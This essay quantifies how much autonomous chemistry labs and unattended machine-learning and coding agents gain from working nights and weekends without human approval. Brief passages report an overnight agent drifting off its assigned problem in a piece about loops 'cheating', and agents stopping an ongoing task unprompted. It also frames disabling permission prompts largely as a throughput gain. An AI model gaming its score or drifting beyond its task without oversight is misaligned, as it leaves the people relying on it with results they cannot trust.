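*A mobile robotic chemist* (Burger, Maffettone and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm on a wheeled base that operated instruments around a laboratory at the University of Liverpool. The researchers wanted a better photocatalyst, a material that helps produce hydrogen from water when light shines on it. The software could vary ten aspects of the mixture. The robot took 16 vials at a time through the machines that dispense solids and liquids, put them under a lamp, and loaded them into a gas chromatograph, which measured the hydrogen. In eight days it ran 688 experiments and found mixtures six times as active as the initial ones. It worked for 172 of the 192 hours, according to LabOnline's *Robot chemist discovers a new catalyst*.

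That is four experiments per working hour. At the same speed, a 40-hour week would have produced 160 experiments instead of 602, and the search would have taken about 30 days instead of eight. The extra hours therefore increased weekly output about 3.8 times. But a daytime laboratory would probably load one last batch into the chromatograph before everyone left, since the analysis takes just under four hours and needs nobody present. That would raise its output from two batches a day to three, or 240 experiments a week, and reduce the gain to 2.5 times.

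Burger and colleagues also compared how long 1,000 experiments take with three methods. The table uses their figures for the two older methods, and its figure for the mobile robot is based on the robot's pace during the eight-day search.

| Method | Experiments per day | Researcher's time | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 2 | 500 days | 700 days |
| Earlier semi-automated robot | 100 | 5 days | 12 days |
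| Mobile robot | 86 | Half a day | 12 days |

The mobile robot ran 60 times as many experiments per week as a chemist working by hand. Extra hours account for a factor of 3.8 and speed for a factor of 16. The paper's own figure of 500 to 1,000 times is based on the researcher's time rather than elapsed time. Most of the speed came from handling vials in batches and overlapping the steps. Burger and colleagues note that a person carrying the samples could in principle keep up, but only by working for eight days without a break.

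The semi-automated robot, which a researcher set up each working day, needed about the same calendar time as the mobile robot. The mobile robot saved the researcher's time and allowed smaller batches. Over 688 experiments, its software could learn from 43 batches of 16, whereas the semi-automated robot would have provided only seven batches of about 100. Burger and colleagues tested the software in 100 simulated searches on a model fitted to their data. It needed 161 experiments on average to come within 5% of the best possible result. The robot could run that many in two days, compared with a full week for a laboratory that works 40 hours a week.

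### Berkeley's A-Lab

The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, makes inorganic powders by mixing ingredients and baking them. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) gave it 57 target compounds that calculations had predicted to be stable or nearly stable. Software trained on published recipes proposed up to five recipes for each target. Robots mixed the powders, baked them in one of four furnaces, ground up the product and recorded its X-ray diffraction pattern, which helps identify a crystal. If less than half the product was the target, another algorithm used the result to propose a new recipe. The laboratory ran 24 hours a day for 17 days, according to the University of Minnesota's *Collaborative breakthrough AI research involving Assistant Professor Chris Bartel published in Nature*. It tested 353 recipes and,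 by the corrected count, made 36 of the targets.

If everything had stopped at 17:00 each day, the same work would have taken more than ten 40-hour weeks, at 35 recipes a week instead of 145. That comparison overstates the gain, because a chemist can load a furnace before going home and collect the samples the next morning. The A-Lab's furnaces heated slowly to 300 °C, then faster to the final temperature, and held it for four hours. This takes about seven hours in total, and the samples then have to cool.

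If staff with the same equipment had filled all four furnaces every working evening, with five samples in each, they would have baked 100 samples a week. The A-Lab, running unattended, baked only about 1.5 times as many. Five is the number of initial recipes for a target, which the A-Lab could bake together because it used one temperature for all of them. With eight samples in each furnace, which is full capacity, the staff would have baked 160 a week, more than the A-Lab did. This assumes that they could have prepared the samples within the working day and found enough recipes that need the same temperature.

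The A-Lab also gained modestly from making better choices during the run. Six of its 36 successes came from recipes that the algorithm had revised after failures. The other 30 came from the initial recipes, which did not depend on anything the A-Lab had found, so a larger laboratory could have made those materials in parallel during the day. However, Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the A-Lab, told Nanowerk in *Meet the autonomous lab of the future* that the important thing was to iterate rapidly rather than to work in parallel. The algorithm also saved some work by skipping recipes whose outcome it could infer from earlier reactions, which cut the number of possible experiments for some targets by up to 80%.

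Sisson (2026) reports in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* that by June 2026 the A-Lab was iterating at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher. Extra hours can explain at most a factor of 4.2, so other causes must explain a factor of at least about 24. Speed can matter far more than hours. *Chemical Reaction Engineering and Catalysis* (2026) cites a microfluidic system that runs reactions in tiny channels and can screen up to 10,000 a day. In one hour it could run more reactions than the A-Lab did in 17 days.

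### The dispute over the A-Lab's materials

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* originally reported 41 successes out of 58 targets. Outside researchers then questioned whether the materials were new and whether the diffraction patterns identified them.

Both questions depend partly on how atoms are arranged. The database that supplied the targets lists every compound as ordered, with each element in its own place in the crystal. In a real sample, two similar metals may share the same places at random, and chemists may already know that disordered version. One target was an ordered compound of barium, zirconium, tin and oxygen. The supplement by Szymanski and colleagues lists a 1996 report of a disordered version with the same composition, in which zirconium and tin share sites. The A-Lab team counts partly disordered versions as successes, so a success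 means that the laboratory made the intended composition and basic structure, but not necessarily a new compound.

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues replied in an *Author Correction* that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound that had been in the software's training data by mistake. After re-analysing the diffraction patterns by hand, they confirmed 36 of the remaining 40 successes and classed the other four as inconclusive. Reviewers checked the re-analysis, and the paper's title no longer includes "novel".

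*MatOS* (2026), which dates the correction to 2026, concludes that the records of autonomous laboratories still need independent scientific checks. The correction lowers the A-Lab's output slightly, from 2.4 accepted materials a day to 2.1. The delay is more serious in calendar time, because the experiments took 17 days and the corrected count came out more than two years after the original paper.

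### Laboratories with language-model agents

In newer systems, language-model agents set up and supervise the search. *La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes a program to run the optimisation cycle and steps in when a result needs interpretation. The team tested it for five days on RoboChem-Flex, a robotic system that pumps chemicals through a small reactor. The agent completed 23 valid experiments, and analytical failures spoiled three more. The best yield rose from 30% in the six starting experiments to 59%.

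The system ran unattended overnight and produced a result about once an hour. The 26 hourly runs took only about one day in five and would all have fitted into a 40-hour week, so the extra hours added little or nothing to total output, although running at night may have made the campaign easier to schedule. Better choices of experiments explain more of the result, since the yield nearly doubled in the 17 experiments after the starting set. The campaign also cost less than one directed by people and used much less starting material. A technician still had to certify the position of the vials before any chemistry could begin, and an operator changed the goal partway through from balancing yield against environmental impact to yield alone.

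Möller and colleagues also cite a catalyst search that compared human experts with an AI agent. The experts spent 34.7 person-hours on reasoning over 160 experiments, while the agent needed about one hour and ran experiments at twice the rate. But the experts tried a wider range of mixtures and found a catalyst that was more active on average than those from two separate agent runs. The agent also made reasoning errors that only people noticed. A laboratory that removes the experts to keep its robots running at night may therefore run more experiments but find a worse catalyst.

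In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026), a researcher approves a whole campaign once, and the agent then chooses measurements within the approved limits. The agent cannot change the limits or control the instrument directly. In a test on a real instrument, it identified the best-performing oxidant and flagged failed sample transfers. When the experimenters replayed the data and allowed a small but sufficient number of measurements, the agent found the best condition sooner than random ordering would on average. Because the campaign is approved in advance, no one needs to make decisions overnight unless something breaks.

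### Long reactions and short ones

*Self-Building Labs*, by Bai, Zhao and colleagues, describes a system that develops robot skills a laboratory lacks. Researchers set the goals and approved the plans. In one experiment, the system took 96 small reactions through 19 robotic stages to make quantum dots, tiny crystals that glow under light. The reactions spent eight hours at 60 °C.

On weekdays, staff can start one eight-hour reaction at 9:00 and another at 17:00, which makes ten a week for each incubator, ignoring preparation. Robots that reload it around the clock can run 21, or 2.1 times as many. As with the spacing of approval gates, the gain is larger for shorter runs. Robots can run 3.7 times as many one-hour reactions, but only 1.4 times as many 24-hour ones. Chemists already let slow reactions run overnight, so a self-driving laboratory saves only the time between the end of a reaction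 and the next morning or Monday.

### What still stops a laboratory at night

Supplies are the easiest problem to plan for. The Liverpool laboratory had room for 39 racks of 16 vials, enough for about six days at full speed. The eight-day search used 43 batches, so it would have needed at least one reload. The system texted the operator when vials ran low. At the A-Lab, people load the powders and wash the sample holders when the clean ones run out. A laboratory that stocks up on Friday afternoon can avoid most of these interruptions until Monday.

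Over a few months in 2019, Burger and colleagues cut the Liverpool system's error rate from 1.5% of samples to 0.5%. At full speed, the system processed about 66 samples in a 16-hour night and 264 over a weekend. If errors strike samples independently, a system with a 0.5% error rate has a 72% chance of running through a night without a fault, but only a 27% chance of running through a weekend. Burger and colleagues thought they could reach a rate of 0.2%, which would raise the weekend chance to 59%. Eight cameras let an operator inspect a fault remotely and often restart the system without coming in.

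The A-Lab had an average exception rate of about 3.9% over its first 2,455 samples. A fault pauses the affected task until a person intervenes, but other parts of the laboratory keep running. Sisson describes how a jammed rack or a spill at night, when the building may have no staff, triggers an alert to an on-call graduate student, who can log in from bed and try to fix it.

Continuous runs of eight or 17 days also overstate what these laboratories usually produce. During 50 days of experiments in 2019, the Liverpool system processed 64 samples a day, about two-thirds of its capacity. The A-Lab made 2,455 samples in a year and a half, or 31 a week. At the speed of its 17-day run, it could have made 35 in an ordinary 40-hour week. Both teams were still developing their equipment, so breakdowns account for only part of the shortfall. Even so, the ability to run all night adds little output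 if a laboratory spends most weeks waiting for repairs, new projects or decisions.

Some faults can waste a whole night because they do not stop the machines. *AEGIS* (2026), a paper on liquid-handling robots, warns that a failed step may produce no error message, only false data that mislead the software in later rounds. Möller and colleagues had a similar problem while their agent was adjusting a liquid mixture to change the shape of its droplets. A light had shifted slightly, and the camera software could not measure two of the droplets. The program gave both the worst possible score, which steered the search away from a promising range of mixtures. An experimentalist traced the fault to the light, and the agent later noticed the scoring mistake. In an unattended run, the software could have kept choosing experiments based on the false scores until morning.

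Safety rules also cause stops. The Liverpool arm halts when it meets unexpected force, and the operator has to judge from the cameras whether it is safe to continue. But restarting remotely doesn't help if someone has to pick up a fallen vial. In *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (2026), Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues had people steer a robot arm through such repairs using a 3D mouse and a camera. The operators finished an interrupted transfer, replaced a missing vial holder and retrieved a dropped vial. The study was small and the faults were staged, but the method would let a person in a later time zone deal with a spill or a jam when it is night at the laboratory. A fault visible on camera would also need much less explanation than half-finished software.

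## Machine-learning experiments left running overnight

Machine-learning experiments run entirely on a computer, so they avoid most of the problems that stop a robotic laboratory at night. One program trains a model and another measures how good it is. If an agent also decides what to try next, the experiments can continue without anyone present.

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), a small program that lets an agent run machine-learning experiments overnight. Others soon tried it and published their own counts.

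### The five-minute loop

The agent edits the code that defines and trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes on one GPU, and measures the validation loss. If the loss has fallen, the agent keeps the edit; otherwise it restores the previous version. It then tries another edit. A person writes the agent's instructions in a text file, and the agent may not change the file that prepares the data and calculates the loss.

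Validation loss measures how badly a model predicts text that it did not see in training. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. If it gave the piece that actually came next a probability *p*, that piece costs −log₂ *p* bits, so a piece with a probability of one-half costs one bit and a piece with a probability of one-eighth costs three. The score is the average cost per byte, which is roughly one letter of English:

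bits per byte = total bits / number of bytes

A lower score is better, and a model that guessed every byte at random would score 8. The score is measured per byte so that results stay comparable when the agent changes how the model splits text into pieces.

Each experiment takes five minutes, so Karpathy expects the agent to run about 12 an hour and 100 in a night. Under the instructions, users disable all of the agent's permission prompts.

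### 126 experiments in a night and 700 in two days

Karpathy's agent completed 126 experiments in one overnight run and reduced the loss by 2.8%, from 0.9979 to 0.9697, according to VentureBeat's *Andrej Karpathy's new open source autoresearch lets you run hundreds of AI*. The run took 10.5 hours on a single H100, a powerful Nvidia GPU, according to adlrocha's *Auto-research*, so the agent averaged the planned 12 experiments an hour.

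Karpathy then left an agent to tune a 12-layer model for two days. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Karpathy applied them together to a 24-layer model from nanochat, an open-source project for training small chatbots. The time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell by 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours on eight H100s. nanochat's *Leaderboard*, which Karpathy maintains, lists the same times.

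The figure of 700 exceeds the 576 five-minute runs that one machine can fit into 48 hours, but the leaderboard notes attribute the improvements to a private version of autoresearch, which need not have the public program's limits. Around the time of the release, Karpathy was also running a larger version on eight H100s, which had completed 276 experiments and kept 29 changes, according to Tan's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*.

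Even with eight GPUs, it is unclear how agents tested 700 changes in two days. According to nanochat's documentation, training a 12-layer model takes about five minutes on all eight, which again allows about 576 runs. Splitting the GPUs among eight separate runs would give roughly the same total, because each run would take about eight times as long. To reach 700, the average run must have taken 4.1 minutes, which is close enough to "about five" to be plausible, especially if some runs crashed early. Some runs may also have tested several changes at once, or "two days" may be a loose description. *Karpathy's Autoresearch* (Bansal, 2026) reports that agents made 110 changes to nanochat in an earlier 12-hour stretch. At that rate, 700 would have taken more than three days.

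### If a person had approved each experiment

If a person on duty from 9 to 5 had to approve every five-minute experiment and always answered instantly, the agent would run 97 experiments each weekday, the last starting at 17:00. That makes 485 a week, compared with 2,016 for an unattended agent. The unattended agent therefore runs 4.16 times as many, just under the ceiling of 4.2.

The table applies the same rule to four reported runs, each starting at 9:00 on a Monday. *Autoresearch on Red Hat OpenShift AI* (Belio, 2026) describes a 24-hour run on H100s without human intervention. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Tobias Lütke, who runs the e-commerce company Shopify, used autoresearch on one of the company's models.

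| Run | Experiments | Unattended | With approval from 9 to 5 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy, overnight | 126 | 10.5 hours | 26 hours | Loss 2.8% lower |
| Karpathy, two days | About 700 | 48 hours | 176 hours | Larger model trains in 11% less time |
| Belio | 198 | 24 hours | 56 hours | Loss 2.3% lower |
| Lütke | 37 | 8 hours | 8 hours | Score 19% higher |

Lütke's run would have fitted into a working day, so running it overnight only freed the machine for daytime use. For Karpathy's shorter run, the time saved depends on the starting time. If it had started at 17:00 on Monday, the unattended agent would have finished at 3:30 on Tuesday and the one needing human approval at 11:20 on Wednesday.

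Nobody would approve a change every five minutes all day. HackerNoon's *I let Karpathy's autoresearch agent run overnight* estimates that a researcher doing the same work by hand manages 10 to 15 experiments on a good day. At that pace, Karpathy's 126 experiments would have taken 8 to 13 working days. An agent that worked only from 9 to 5 would still run six to ten times as many experiments as that researcher, so removing the manual work increases output more than adding nights and weekends does.

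### Why the loop can do without people

When autoresearch tries a bad idea, it loses five minutes. In one user's overnight run on a small Mac, 26 of the 35 experiments failed or crashed, according to VentureBeat, and the agent carried on from the last version that worked. The agent edits a single file on a separate branch of the code, so undoing a change takes seconds and affects nobody else.

The automatic score matters even more because it replaces most of the human review. A person needs to read only the changes that pass, about 20 out of 700 in the two-day run. At 0.8 hours per review, as in the earlier example of a team that checks 50 changes a week, reading those 20 takes 16 hours. Reading all 700 would take one person 14 weeks. People still make the final decision, and the nanochat project rejects changes that improve the score but bloat the code or work for only one size of model.

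According to Kahn, Karpathy thinks agents can improve anything whose measure is reasonably efficient to calculate or has a more efficient substitute. Lütke used this approach on Liquid, Shopify's software for filling in web-page templates. Willison (2026) reports that about 120 automated experiments, scored by a test suite and a speed benchmark, led to 93 commits (saved changes) and made the software 53% faster at its main job. But many fields have no such measure. adlrocha cites a new drug's efficacy and a hypothesis that takes ten years to test. An agent working on either could generate candidates all night but could not determine by morning which were good.

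An agent with a score to improve can still work on the wrong problem. The chip company Cerebras asked an overnight agent to reduce a model's memory use. By morning, the agent had spent twelve hours of computing on a different question, how few of the model's weights are needed to maintain performance, according to Cerebras' *How to stop your autoresearch loop from cheating*. A person who checked on it before bed might have saved most of that time.

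Agents may also stop without being asked to. In March 2026, one user found that GPT-5.4 would not follow an instruction to loop forever, while Claude Opus 4.6 kept going for more than 12 hours and 118 experiments, according to Latent Space's *Autoresearch* (2026). But when the AI company Prime Intellect ran about 10,000 experiments on a similar task, its Opus agent repeatedly stopped, while OpenAI's Codex never did but sometimes spent hours adjusting the same few settings. The software around the model therefore probably matters as much as the model, and a short afternoon trial is a sensible precaution before relying on either agent for a weekend.

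### Diminishing returns

An agent that runs 4.2 times as many experiments does not improve a model in proportion. *Scaling autoresearch*, by the developers of SkyPilot, a tool for running jobs on cloud computers, describes giving an agent 16 GPUs for eight hours. The agent submitted about 910 experiments, of which about 700 produced valid results, and reduced the loss from 1.003 to 0.974. The table shows the reported progress and how long a single GPU would need for the same experiments at ten an hour, which is SkyPilot's figure including set-up and the agent's thinking time.

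| Experiments | Best loss | Share of total improvement | Time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.981 | 76% | 20 hours |
| 420 | 0.977 | 90% | 42 hours |
| 560 | 0.975 | 97% | 56 hours |
| 700 | 0.974 | 100% | 70 hours |

In the remaining experiments, each gain was below 0.0001. By this curve, a GPU working 40 hours a week would achieve about 90% of the improvement in its first week. An unattended GPU would achieve all of it by Thursday morning, with little further improvement after that. The extra 128 hours add only about a tenth of the improvement, but they produce results much sooner. The unattended GPU would reach a loss of 0.977 by 3:00 on Wednesday, while one working only from 9 to 5 would reach it late the following Monday morning.

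SkyPilot's developers think further progress would have required new ideas for the model's design or longer training runs. Prime Intellect likewise found that agents were very good at tuning settings and combining known methods, but struggled to produce new ideas and needed human discoveries to keep improving. In Backlist's *NanoGPT-Bench*, which used a research task that took people months, Codex, Claude Code and autoresearch recovered only 9.3% of the human progress, mostly by tuning settings.

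That limit may already have moved. CLS (June 2026) reported in *Excited to share these preliminary results on our internal autoresearch system* that a system at the AI company Recursive had set the best results on nanochat and a similar public contest, without being adapted to either. The loop also lets people add new ideas to the instructions each morning, so the next night's work doesn't have to start where gains had levelled off.

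### More GPUs in the daytime

SkyPilot's agent ran overnight on 16 GPUs for eight hours, the length of a working day. The developers estimate that one GPU would have taken about 72 hours to reach the same loss. If both runs started at 9:00 on Monday, the 16 GPUs would finish at 17:00 that day, and the single GPU, running unattended day and night, would finish at about 9:00 on Thursday. A single GPU that ran only from 9:00 to 17:00 on weekdays would finish on Thursday of the following week.

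A researcher with enough GPUs does not need to run experiments overnight. At SkyPilot's 90 experiments an hour, Karpathy's 126 would take 84 minutes. But the 72 hours come from a simulation and match the time one GPU would need to run 700 experiments. The comparison shows how quickly 16 GPUs get through a list of experiments, and is weaker evidence of how well an agent would have chosen them one at a time. Karpathy's single-GPU run achieved nearly the same percentage improvement with 126 experiments, though it started from a different version of the code.

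Testing one change at a time lets the agent learn from every result before choosing the next experiment. But when SkyPilot's agent tried six model widths in a single five-minute round, it immediately saw that wider was better, up to a point. Testing one at a time on a single GPU, it might have tried a slightly wider model, seen no improvement and moved on.

SkyPilot's 16 GPUs ran only nine times as many experiments as one GPU. If smaller groups are equally inefficient, matching one GPU that runs all week would take about 7.5 GPUs running from 9 to 5 on weekdays, rather than the 4.2 needed at perfect efficiency. The run used 128 GPU-hours, compared with 72 for the single GPU, or about $260 instead of $144 at SkyPilot's prices. Other companies that rent out computing report better results. VESSL AI's *Don't tie a GPU to your agent* describes running the experiments in parallel four times as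 fast at the same cost. In Modal's *Autoscaling autoresearch*, an agent ran 113 experiments in 15 hours on a varying number of GPUs and finished the main training runs five times as fast as a single workstation would have. All three companies have an interest in people using more machines.

With enough GPUs, a team can run a night's worth of experiments during the day, but a person still couldn't practically approve each step. At 90 experiments an hour, that person would have 40 seconds for each one.

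### Overfitting to the score

Every experiment in the loop uses the same validation text, so after hundreds of attempts the agent may have found changes that suit that text and do little for any other, a problem called overfitting. The agent also keeps any edit that lowers the loss, and among a hundred edits that do nothing, a few will look helpful by chance. Karpathy has acknowledged the risk, and some improvements from one session did not recur in the next, according to adlrocha.

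The larger model provides a good test because the agent did not directly optimise its score on CORE, which combines 22 evaluations. The leaderboard ranks models by training time, but a model must beat GPT-2 on CORE to qualify. Before the 20 changes, seven training runs averaged 0.2571, just above the 0.2565 needed to match GPT-2. Afterwards, five runs averaged 0.2690, even though nanochat had cut the amount of training text relative to the model's size by about 8%. Scores vary a good deal from run to run, but the difference is nearly four standard errors, assuming both sets of runs vary equally. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, and at least some of what the agent found in those two days was a real improvement.

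Overfitting to the five-minute limit is harder to avoid. In SkyPilot's run, models with ten or more layers crashed or did worse because they could not complete enough training steps in five minutes. A deeper model might have done best with an hour of training, but the agent could not test this. Scores also depended on the hardware. The agent noticed that identical settings scored about 0.005 lower on three of its 16 GPUs, which were a faster type. If the starting score came from one of the slower GPUs, the faster ones could account for up to a sixth of the total improvement.

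A team can guard against these errors by treating the night's results as candidates and retesting them on a larger model. This needn't take much of anyone's time. The five confirmation runs on the 24-layer model took about nine hours of training in total, which fits in one more night.

### Five research papers without a score

Most research has no metric that an agent can check every five minutes to see whether it is doing well. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, October 2026) describes five consecutive runs in which an agent chose its own question about a societal problem, analysed public data and wrote a paper. The agent was Codex with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol model, and the computations ran on a laptop.

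The agents took between 6.5 and 11.7 active hours to reach a first draft. They never asked for permission and received no research advice from people. The subscription's usage limits forced them to stop, with stops totaling between 1 and 6.3 hours per run and making up 22% of the total time to the five drafts. In the worst case, 11.7 hours of work took 18 hours. A second agent sent a standard message to resume after each stop. If a person had had to send it, a stop at midnight would have lasted until morning.

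The papers were sound but unexciting. Claude Opus 5.5 reran the analysis behind each draft and reproduced the reported numbers, but it found 40 problems. The most important concerned interpretation. In one paper on wetlands, the agent had reported an improvement from satellite data, even though scrambled data produced equally large changes. The agent withdrew the conclusion after the review.

Two other AI models then each reviewed the five final papers twice. On a scale of 1 to 10, Google's Gemini 4 Argon gave them an average of 5.4 and Muse Wonder gave them 4.1. Gemini rated all five good enough for a workshop, a less selective venue than a main conference. Muse agreed in three of its ten reviews and rated the paper borderline in the other seven. Neither model clearly recommended any paper for the main track of a leading conference. Both rated correctness well above novelty, and in 19 of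 the 20 reviews they judged the main answer partly predictable from the study's design. No human reviewers have yet confirmed these ratings, which Fujimura calls uncalibrated.

More nights might produce more papers without many more ideas. Although no run had access to the others, four of the five used the same kind of satellite data, and the last two relied on the same national inventory of wetlands. This overlap may be the equivalent, for research questions, of autoresearch's flat curve.

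The agents' choice of question was the weakest part of the work, and they made it between 33 and 72 minutes after starting. A researcher could check it without delaying the work much. If a run starts at 15:30, the question is ready by 16:42, and the researcher can approve or reject it before going home. If the researcher had answered immediately and the runs had stopped for the same usage limits, four of the five drafts would have been ready by 9:00 the next morning, and the fifth at 9:31.

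## How long coding agents wait for people

Few agents run experiments all night. Many more write software with a developer close by, and records of those sessions show how much of the time an agent is idle. In *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) analysed one day of records from a coding agent in commercial use, covering 35,037 sessions. A session is one continuing conversation between a user and an agent, together with the files and programs the agent has open.

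In the median session, the agent was running its model or tools 20% of the time. In 70% of sessions, it was running them less than half the time. Most pauses lasted between 1 and 10 minutes, and some lasted overnight.

An agent that worked 100% of the time instead of 20% would run for five times as many hours. This is more than the 4.2-fold maximum from adding nights and weekends, because sessions also pause while people are at their desks. But a team would gain far less than that by removing approvals, because agents also stop when they finish their tasks.

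### Why sessions sit idle

The idle 80% combines several kinds of waiting. The agent may need approval, or it may have finished while the user reads the answer, tests the change, decides what to ask next or is away. Some users never come back. Chang and colleagues mention waits for approval, for a follow-up instruction and for results from a subagent, a second agent that does part of the job for the first. Waiting for a subagent doesn't involve a person.

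Permission prompts appear to account for little of the time coding agents spend waiting for people, based on more detailed logs. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,265 Claude Code and Codex sessions from 43 developers. The time before a user's next message took up 92.3% of all session time, while tool time took up 4.8% across both products. For Claude Code, tool time would include any wait at a permission prompt, because *TraceLab* measured it from the agent's call to the result.

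The Codex data separate a command's own running time from the delay around it, which includes any wait for approval. The median delay was 0.13 seconds, and 99% of delays were no longer than 10 seconds. The developers may have switched off many of the approval prompts, so other teams could lose more time waiting for approval. An agent can also end its turn by asking whether to go ahead, and the wait for that answer counts as the user's time.

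Half of the waits for a user's next message were shorter than 1.4 minutes, but the mean was 46.7 minutes, and one wait in a hundred lasted at least 13.9 hours. When Zhu and colleagues counted only the first hour of each wait, the time spent waiting for the user fell from 7.6 hours per session to 1.2, so about 84% of it came after the first hour. A few long waits account for most of the total, as they do for the mean wait for a reviewer.

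Yet the agents would have been idle most of the time even without the long absences, since waiting for users still made up 64.3% of session time with the one-hour cap. A team that only shortens overnight waits would leave its agents idle during many short pauses in the day.

*Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, found a similar overall pattern. It examined 13.5 million GitHub Copilot sessions by 3.2 million users in the first week of June 2026. Almost all of the sessions had more than one turn, and in the median multi-turn session, the gaps between turns took up 80.1% of the time.

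| Study | Sessions | Idle time | Length of a typical pause | Long pauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | 35,037 | 80% of the median session | Mostly 1 to 10 minutes | Some overnight |
| Liu and colleagues | 13.5 million | 80.1% of the median session with several turns | 2.9 to 4.1 minutes, or 25.2 minutes | Some over a day |
| Zhu and colleagues | 4,265 | 92.3% of all session time | 1.4 minutes | 1% at least 13.9 hours |

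The figures for a typical pause in the Copilot data are hard to reconcile. Liu and colleagues report a median user idle time of 25.2 minutes between turns, but a median gap across a turn boundary of 2.9 minutes between model calls and 4.1 minutes between tool calls. They also report a median session length of only 4.2 minutes. They do not explain the difference. The shorter figures agree better with the other two studies, so a typical pause probably lasts a few minutes.

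The Copilot study also found that agents make 87% of model calls on their own, without a new message from the user. This figure counts calls rather than time, so it doesn't show how long agents wait for people. An agent can make ten calls in a minute and then wait an hour for the next message.

### Evenings and weekends

Coding agents mostly work when their users do. In the Copilot data, daytime activity peaked at about four to five times the baseline, then fell substantially overnight and on weekends. Model calls and tool calls followed the same curve as sessions, so not many developers were leaving agents running until morning. The sample comes entirely from the United States, so time zone differences blur the pattern only a little.

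There were fewer sessions at weekends, but they averaged roughly 27 to 33 model calls, compared with 22 to 28 on weekdays. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers may take on more ambitious tasks when nobody interrupts them. Users whose agents work in long loops, with a median of 20 tool calls per turn, were also relatively more active at weekends. The records do not show whether these users stayed at their computers.

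Anthropic's Economic Index report for June (2026) shows that overall use of Claude, including ordinary conversations, also follows the working week. Personal requests rise sharply at the weekend.

The Copilot data cover agents inside two code editors, Visual Studio and VS Code, but not Copilot's cloud agent, which runs on GitHub's servers and can keep working after a developer closes their laptop. The drop at night therefore reflects interactive use, and activity by unattended agents may fall less.

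### How far an agent gets before it stops

Even with every permission, an agent would not work far into the night on an ordinary request. Only about one turn in a thousand in Anthropic's February study lasted more than 45 minutes, so an agent given a typical request at 17:00 will almost certainly have stopped by 17:45.

The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggests this was partly because the number of users doubled by mid-February, and partly because people returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work. Turn length also depends on the model's speed, so a shorter turn does not necessarily mean the agent did less.

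Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) counts actions instead of minutes, using about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A typical session had about four turns, and each request led to around 10 actions on average, such as reading a file or running a command. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it.

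When Claude also made most of the planning decisions, it took about 16 actions per request, compared with eight when users controlled the details of execution. Requests from experts in the task led to about 12 actions, compared with about five for novices. These are correlations, and the study leaves out non-interactive use, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity. Still, they suggest that users can get longer runs by delegating more of the plan and describing the problem precisely.

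Users also skip manual approval more often as they gain experience. According to the February study, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share exceeded 40%. The shares are probably higher now, because auto mode became the default in August.

Experienced users watch what the agent does, however. They interrupted it in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. About a third of all interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction. If the same share holds for experienced users, they gave such help in about 3% of turns. Nobody gives this help to an agent running overnight, so switching off approvals removes less human help during the day than at night.

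Removing approvals would also leave most of the agent's own stops in place, because the agent sought approval in only 11% of them, while it offered a choice between approaches in 35%. A user can prevent the wait over a choice by telling the agent in advance to pick one approach and note the alternatives. This makes sense if the user would find a wrong version in the morning more useful than a question.

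Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. To keep an agent busy all night, a user has to give it either a large task, which is likely to raise more questions, or a list of small ones.

Small, separate tasks often need no further instructions. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (Sohail, Kurmantayev et al., 2026) examined 7,581 pull requests that Copilot's cloud agent had opened after developers assigned it an issue. Nobody asked the agent for more work in 58% of them, and the rest had a median of two rounds of feedback. The agent's first run after feedback was on average 8.4 minutes shorter than its initial run because most of the work was already done.

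Developers merged 62% of the pull requests that received no feedback, compared with 78% of those that received some, so a lack of feedback did not always mean that the work was good. People may have decided that some of the changes without feedback were not worth fixing.

One of the pull requests was open for 6 hours and 17 minutes, but the agent worked for only about a tenth of that time. It worked for about 17 minutes before a developer asked for a change. It then worked for another 10 minutes, received more comments, and finished after a third run of 10 minutes. If the first run had ended in the evening, each round of feedback could have delayed the work by a night.

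### What a pause costs in computing

Waiting also costs money. To choose its next step, a language model needs the whole conversation so far, including the files and test results the agent has read. The server stores the results of processing this text in a KV cache, so at the next step it only has to process what is new. The cache takes up expensive memory, so servers delete it after it has gone unused for a while, which was five minutes in the deployment that Chang and colleagues studied.

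If the user returns after six minutes, the server has to process the entire conversation again. The study estimates costs using Claude Opus 4.6's prices, which are $0.50 per million tokens (pieces of text) to read from the cache and $6.25 per million to process text and store it again. One session in the study had grown to 166,721 tokens by its last step. Reading that much from the cache costs about 8 cents, while processing it again costs $1.04.

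The cache expired at least once in 59.4% of sessions, and reprocessing made up 31.5% of the estimated cost of all sessions. Most pauses last between 1 and 10 minutes, so many end just after the cache expires.

Zhu and colleagues estimate a lower figure: keeping the cache through every pause for a user would have cut the cost of their sessions by at most 12.8%. Part of the difference comes from what the two studies count. The first study's saving falls from 31.5% to about 29% when the cost of reading from the cache is included. Zhu and colleagues also count only the losses that follow a user's pause, although a cache can also expire during a long tool call. The rest of the difference probably comes from the products and their users. In the *TraceLab* data, the possible saving was 16.2% for Claude Code and 8.5% for Codex.

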